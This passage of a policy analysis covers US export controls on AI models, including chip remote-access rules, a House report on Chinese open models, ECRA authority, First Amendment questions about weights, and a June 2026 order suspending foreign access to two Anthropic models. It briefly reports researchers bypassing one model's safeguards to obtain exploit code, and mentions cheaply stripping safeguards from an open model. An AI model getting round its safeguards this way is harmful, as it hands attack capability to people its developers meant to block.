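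The remote-access rule, which is in force, affects developing open models more than using them. It restricts Chinese companies that rent large numbers of American chips, and Moonshot has warned that its major releases may slow as a result. The rule does little to stop anyone from running a model that is already public. 腾讯科技 estimates that K3's weights fit on a little over 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The roughly 760 H100s that a data center can supply to Chinese customers without a licence could hold ten copies.

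### The dispute in Washington

Since BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026, US export rules have had no general licence requirement for open or closed weights. Proposals to restrict open models have not succeeded. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The same month, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

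The House report of November 20 makes much the same argument. The Republican chairmen of the two committees began their investigation in April and looked at three American companies that use Chinese open models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They also concluded that the United States has no open alternative that competes with them on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report, but by Raschka's measure it is about three months behind the best Chinese model.

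The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to replace it. An AI model may be harder to trace than a radio mast because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) put the number at more than 170,000 by December.

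The report recommends building up American open models, finding out where Chinese ones are in use, and penalizing developers that extract abilities from American models without permission. It would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These proposals mostly concern the use of models within the United States. An export control such as 4E091 could not have addressed that use, because it governed weights that left the United States or moved between foreign companies, and it exempted published weights.

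Some of the chairmen's objections concern Chinese control. The chairmen say that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help Chinese developers undercut American ones, and that companies that come to depend on Chinese models may later face higher prices or stricter terms. K3's licence already requires some large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. American models would avoid much of this problem. It is less clear how serious the problem is once a company has downloaded a model, since Beijing cannot remove the file, though it could cut off newer versions.

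The chairmen also worry that anyone can misuse a capable open model. They write that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. American models would not solve this problem, because criminals could presumably misuse an equally capable model in the same way if Amazon published one.

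Supporters of open models think the benefits are worth this risk. In July the investment firm a16z organized a public letter, which Nvidia, Perplexity AI and other companies signed. According to 李, it argued that the most advanced open and closed models should coexist, and that open ones help with security, innovation and countries' control over their own AI. Moonshot makes a similar case, adding that users get more privacy and control over their data. Many of these companies profit from open models, Nvidia most obviously, but the argument about national control is strong for a foreign government that has seen the US change its export rules twice in two years.

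Others object to open models regardless of who makes them. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who described a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI competes with those models, so it too has a commercial interest.

Promoting American open models would undercut both a weights rule and a ban on foreign training runs. A strong enough American release could free closed models from control under the 2025 exemption, just as a Chinese one could. It would also give foreign companies a better starting point than they could lawfully have built for themselves under the ban.

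## Legal authority and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

BIS can issue a rule on model weights or a ban on training runs only if Congress has authorized it. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress wrote with goods, software and technical information in mind. Weights fit that law better than training runs do, and it is unclear whether the law covers customers who use a chip or a model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless relied on ECRA to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

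### What ECRA lets BIS regulate

Under ECRA, BIS can require a licence to export or reexport an item, or to transfer it within a foreign country. It can base the requirement on the item, the destination, the recipient or the end use. BIS can also control what "US persons" (roughly, American citizens, permanent residents and companies) do, even if no American item is involved. That power covers only a short list of activities, mainly work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and support for foreign military, security or intelligence services.

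Weights count as an item if they are "technology". ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A model cannot run without its weights, so BIS had a reasonable basis for listing them in ECCN 4E091. It never enforced that entry, so nobody had much reason to challenge the classification in court.

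ECRA gives BIS no general power over what foreigners do with computers. To stop the Brazilian company in the earlier examples from training a very large model, BIS would have to act through something the law does cover:

- BIS could use an end-use control on the chips. If the company already had them, BIS would have to argue that the larger run was an in-country transfer, much as the remote-access rule treats a data center's new Chinese customers.
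- BIS could make a limit on training a condition of the company's chip licence. This is probably the safest course legally, because BIS could have refused the licence altogether.
- BIS could forbid American engineers and cloud companies to help with the run, if it could connect the model to weapons or to a foreign military or intelligence service. In October 2022 it used this power to restrict Americans' work at advanced chip factories in China, reasoning that the chips could contribute to weapons. The same reasoning would be a stretch for a Brazilian translation model.

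BIS could probably write a partial ban on foreign training under existing law, but extending it to American developers at home, as Al Ramiah and colleagues want, would need a new statute.

ECRA also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to ask for comments before they issue a rule and lets courts review their decisions. BIS could therefore impose the remote-access rule first and take comments later. A company can still argue in court that BIS exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it cannot use the usual argument that the agency acted arbitrarily.

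### Whether renting computing power is an export

Companies have relied widely on BIS's view that renting out computing power is not an export. On this view, the customer only sends data and receives results, without any transfer of controlled technology or source code. BIS issued opinions on this in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown says all three are still on the BIS website.

The remote-access rule controls the chips, which avoids the question but leaves a gap inside the United States. If a data center in Virginia buys its chips from a warehouse in Texas, the sale is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country, so the rule does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting those chips.

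The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items alongside exports, reexports and transfers, including by issuing licences and imposing penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes the bill as covering cases where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then license the rental, in Virginia or Malaysia, and presumably limit the size of training runs as a condition of the licence. Because the bill covers software and technology as well as goods, it might also give BIS clearer authority over access to models.

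The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, but the Senate has been slower. In 2025 Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, filed an amendment to add it to the annual defense bill, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. That attempt evidently failed, because the bill still needed the House vote a few months later. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as with the Senate Banking Committee. A July 2026 news report on the *Tech* (2026) page of Senator Banks's office named three chip bills that senators expected to add to the next defense bill, and this one was not among them. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

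In June 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports would give officials some of the information they need to enforce a limit on training, but companies that preferred not to know about their customers could choose not to report.

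Mayer Brown takes the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. The Act is some evidence of that, but it is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to send them abroad closely resembles a prior restraint.

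American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption software as a munition. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing source code printed in the book. The State Department allowed the book but refused the disk. In 1996 a federal judge upheld the refusal, accepting that the government was concerned with what the code could do on a computer rather than the ideas in it.

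Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held, by two to one, that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the larger panel ruled. The law professor Peter Junger also sued, and in 2000 another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

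These cases help developers less than they might seem to. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights the way a programmer can read Bernstein's code to learn how his method works.

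Another article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which the government can restrict only for the most compelling reasons. But Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a model can output opinions that neither its developer nor its user holds, so it is hard to say whose speech its answers are. That article still accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

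Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think it probably protects text that a person produces with a model, which is presumably why they regard restrictions on releasing open models, or on offering access to a model through an API, as a prior restraint. The government could therefore lose a case over such a restriction even if the court agreed that weights are unprotected.

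BIS has mostly avoided the question by leaving published technology out of the export regulations. But BIS wrote that exclusion and can narrow it, as it did when it kept controls on some encryption software that anyone could download. A rule against publishing weights would be much harder to defend in court than 4E091, because it would also keep the weights from Americans. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, warned the Commerce Department that it might have to tailor any measures on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

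In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment safeguards. The usual safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Officials must decide quickly, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government must prove that the restriction is justified. Courts also expect clear criteria, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

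4E091 would have done badly by those standards. BIS applied a presumption of denial to most of the world, which put the burden on the applicant, and ECRA allows little review in court. The government would lose some speed and secrecy by fixing this, but a court would then be less likely to strike down the whole system.

A training ban probably raises a weaker First Amendment objection. It would limit the amount of computing regardless of content, and a training run communicates nothing while it is under way. A developer could reply that a government can suppress speech by restricting the means of producing it, such as newsprint. The developer would have a better case if the ban also kept researchers from publishing their methods. Mark and Scher call classifying AI research a classic prior restraint.

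The First Amendment objection is weaker still against an export ban. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the Brazilian company could not raise the objection, although an American developer that wanted to publish its weights could.

### The two letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

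At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses such letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, without publishing a rule. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls the order the first export-control measure to target specific AI models.

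The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

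In a second letter on June 26, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to the public. Officials may have treated the two models differently because they trusted a short list of users more than they trusted the safeguards, but they did not say so.

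The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access began to return on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to search its models for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work on standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and some of its computing power for testing and research.

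### The stated grounds, and what remains unexplained

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. One was a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

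Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for the second ground. But it says nobody had ever used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. A risk of diversion to Russian military intelligence does not explain why a software company's employees in Canada needed a licence.

Both grounds also depend on Anthropic having exported something. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It did not identify what the two models were necessary to develop, produce or use, as ECRA's definition of technology requires. It also treated online access as a "release" of the model. Under the regulations, a release normally means letting a foreigner see or hear controlled technology or source code, but a customer who asks Fable 5 to fix a bug sees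 only the answer. The government could argue that some answers, such as working exploit code, are dangerous enough to control in themselves. That would fit Mayer Brown's narrower reading of the order, in which BIS was concerned with what these models could produce and was not claiming power over AI models in general.

If the department's broad theory were right, BIS would hardly have needed a separate chip control in November to deal with remote access. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because renting a chip and querying a model are different services, but they suggest that BIS was not confident enough in the June theory to rely on it again.

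The factual case is also incomplete. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not give specific details of the concern, and that the government had so far given only verbal evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to nearly a year of disputes between the administration and Anthropic, partly over military uses of Claude, and says it is hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not name a standard that the model had failed on June 12 and met on June 30.

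A court might have cleared up some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the government of exceeding its powers under ECRA and other laws. The department lifted the order a week after the company sued, so the court may have had nothing left to vacate.

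### Comparison with the 2025 weights rule

The June order and the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights both used export law to keep advanced models from foreign adversaries, but otherwise had little in common.

| | 2025 weights rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless no better than the best open model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by name |
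| Online access from abroad | No new restriction | Licence needed |
| Companies from the 18 partner countries | Mostly exempt | Licence needed |
| Foreign staff of American developers | Exempt if permanent | Licence needed; exempt for Mythos 5 from June 26 |
| Time to comply | Four months | None |

The government issued the order three days after the release, and both models were off within hours. If officials had discovered that a new model was helping terrorists make a pathogen, a rule with four months' notice would have been useless.

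But that speed depended on Anthropic being an American company that obeyed immediately and still had the only lawful copies of the weights. If it had published them on June 9, Lutnick's letter would have come too late. If Anthropic's tests were right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could get the same exploit code from other models, so the order may have added little security even while it was in force.

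The order mostly harmed people the government had no complaint against. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. American customers lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. They conclude that foreign access to the best models is now a privilege that Washington can withdraw in days, even from allies. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an order meant to protect US national security gave allies a reason to depend on Moonshot or Alibaba.

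Some of this disruption came from the order's poor design rather than from controlling access as such. The government could have exempted partner countries and Anthropic's staff from the start, as BIS largely did in 2025, or given the company a week to build a nationality check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider such checks now. A company that already had them could have kept its American users online, though foreign users would still have lost access.

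The order was also very hard to predict. A developer could usually have foreseen that it would need a licence under 4E091, but not that a bypass found by another company's researchers would take its product off the market. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that business customers either consider open models they can own or avoid the newest models.

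On June 26, at the government's request, a second AI company released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, though no law required this. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner noted in October that the administration had not published the framework behind it, which left developers unsure which models it covered. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary entry on its control list, so that developers would know before release which models needed a licence.

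The June episode is weak evidence against general controls on models, because a published rule with a threshold, a notice period and exemptions for allies would have avoided many of the problems. It is equally weak evidence that a weights rule would work. Nobody applied to send the weights abroad or accused a foreign company of stealing them. The Commerce Department was dealing with one cooperative American company, whereas BIS wrote 4E091 partly for foreign developers that might move a file without telling anyone.
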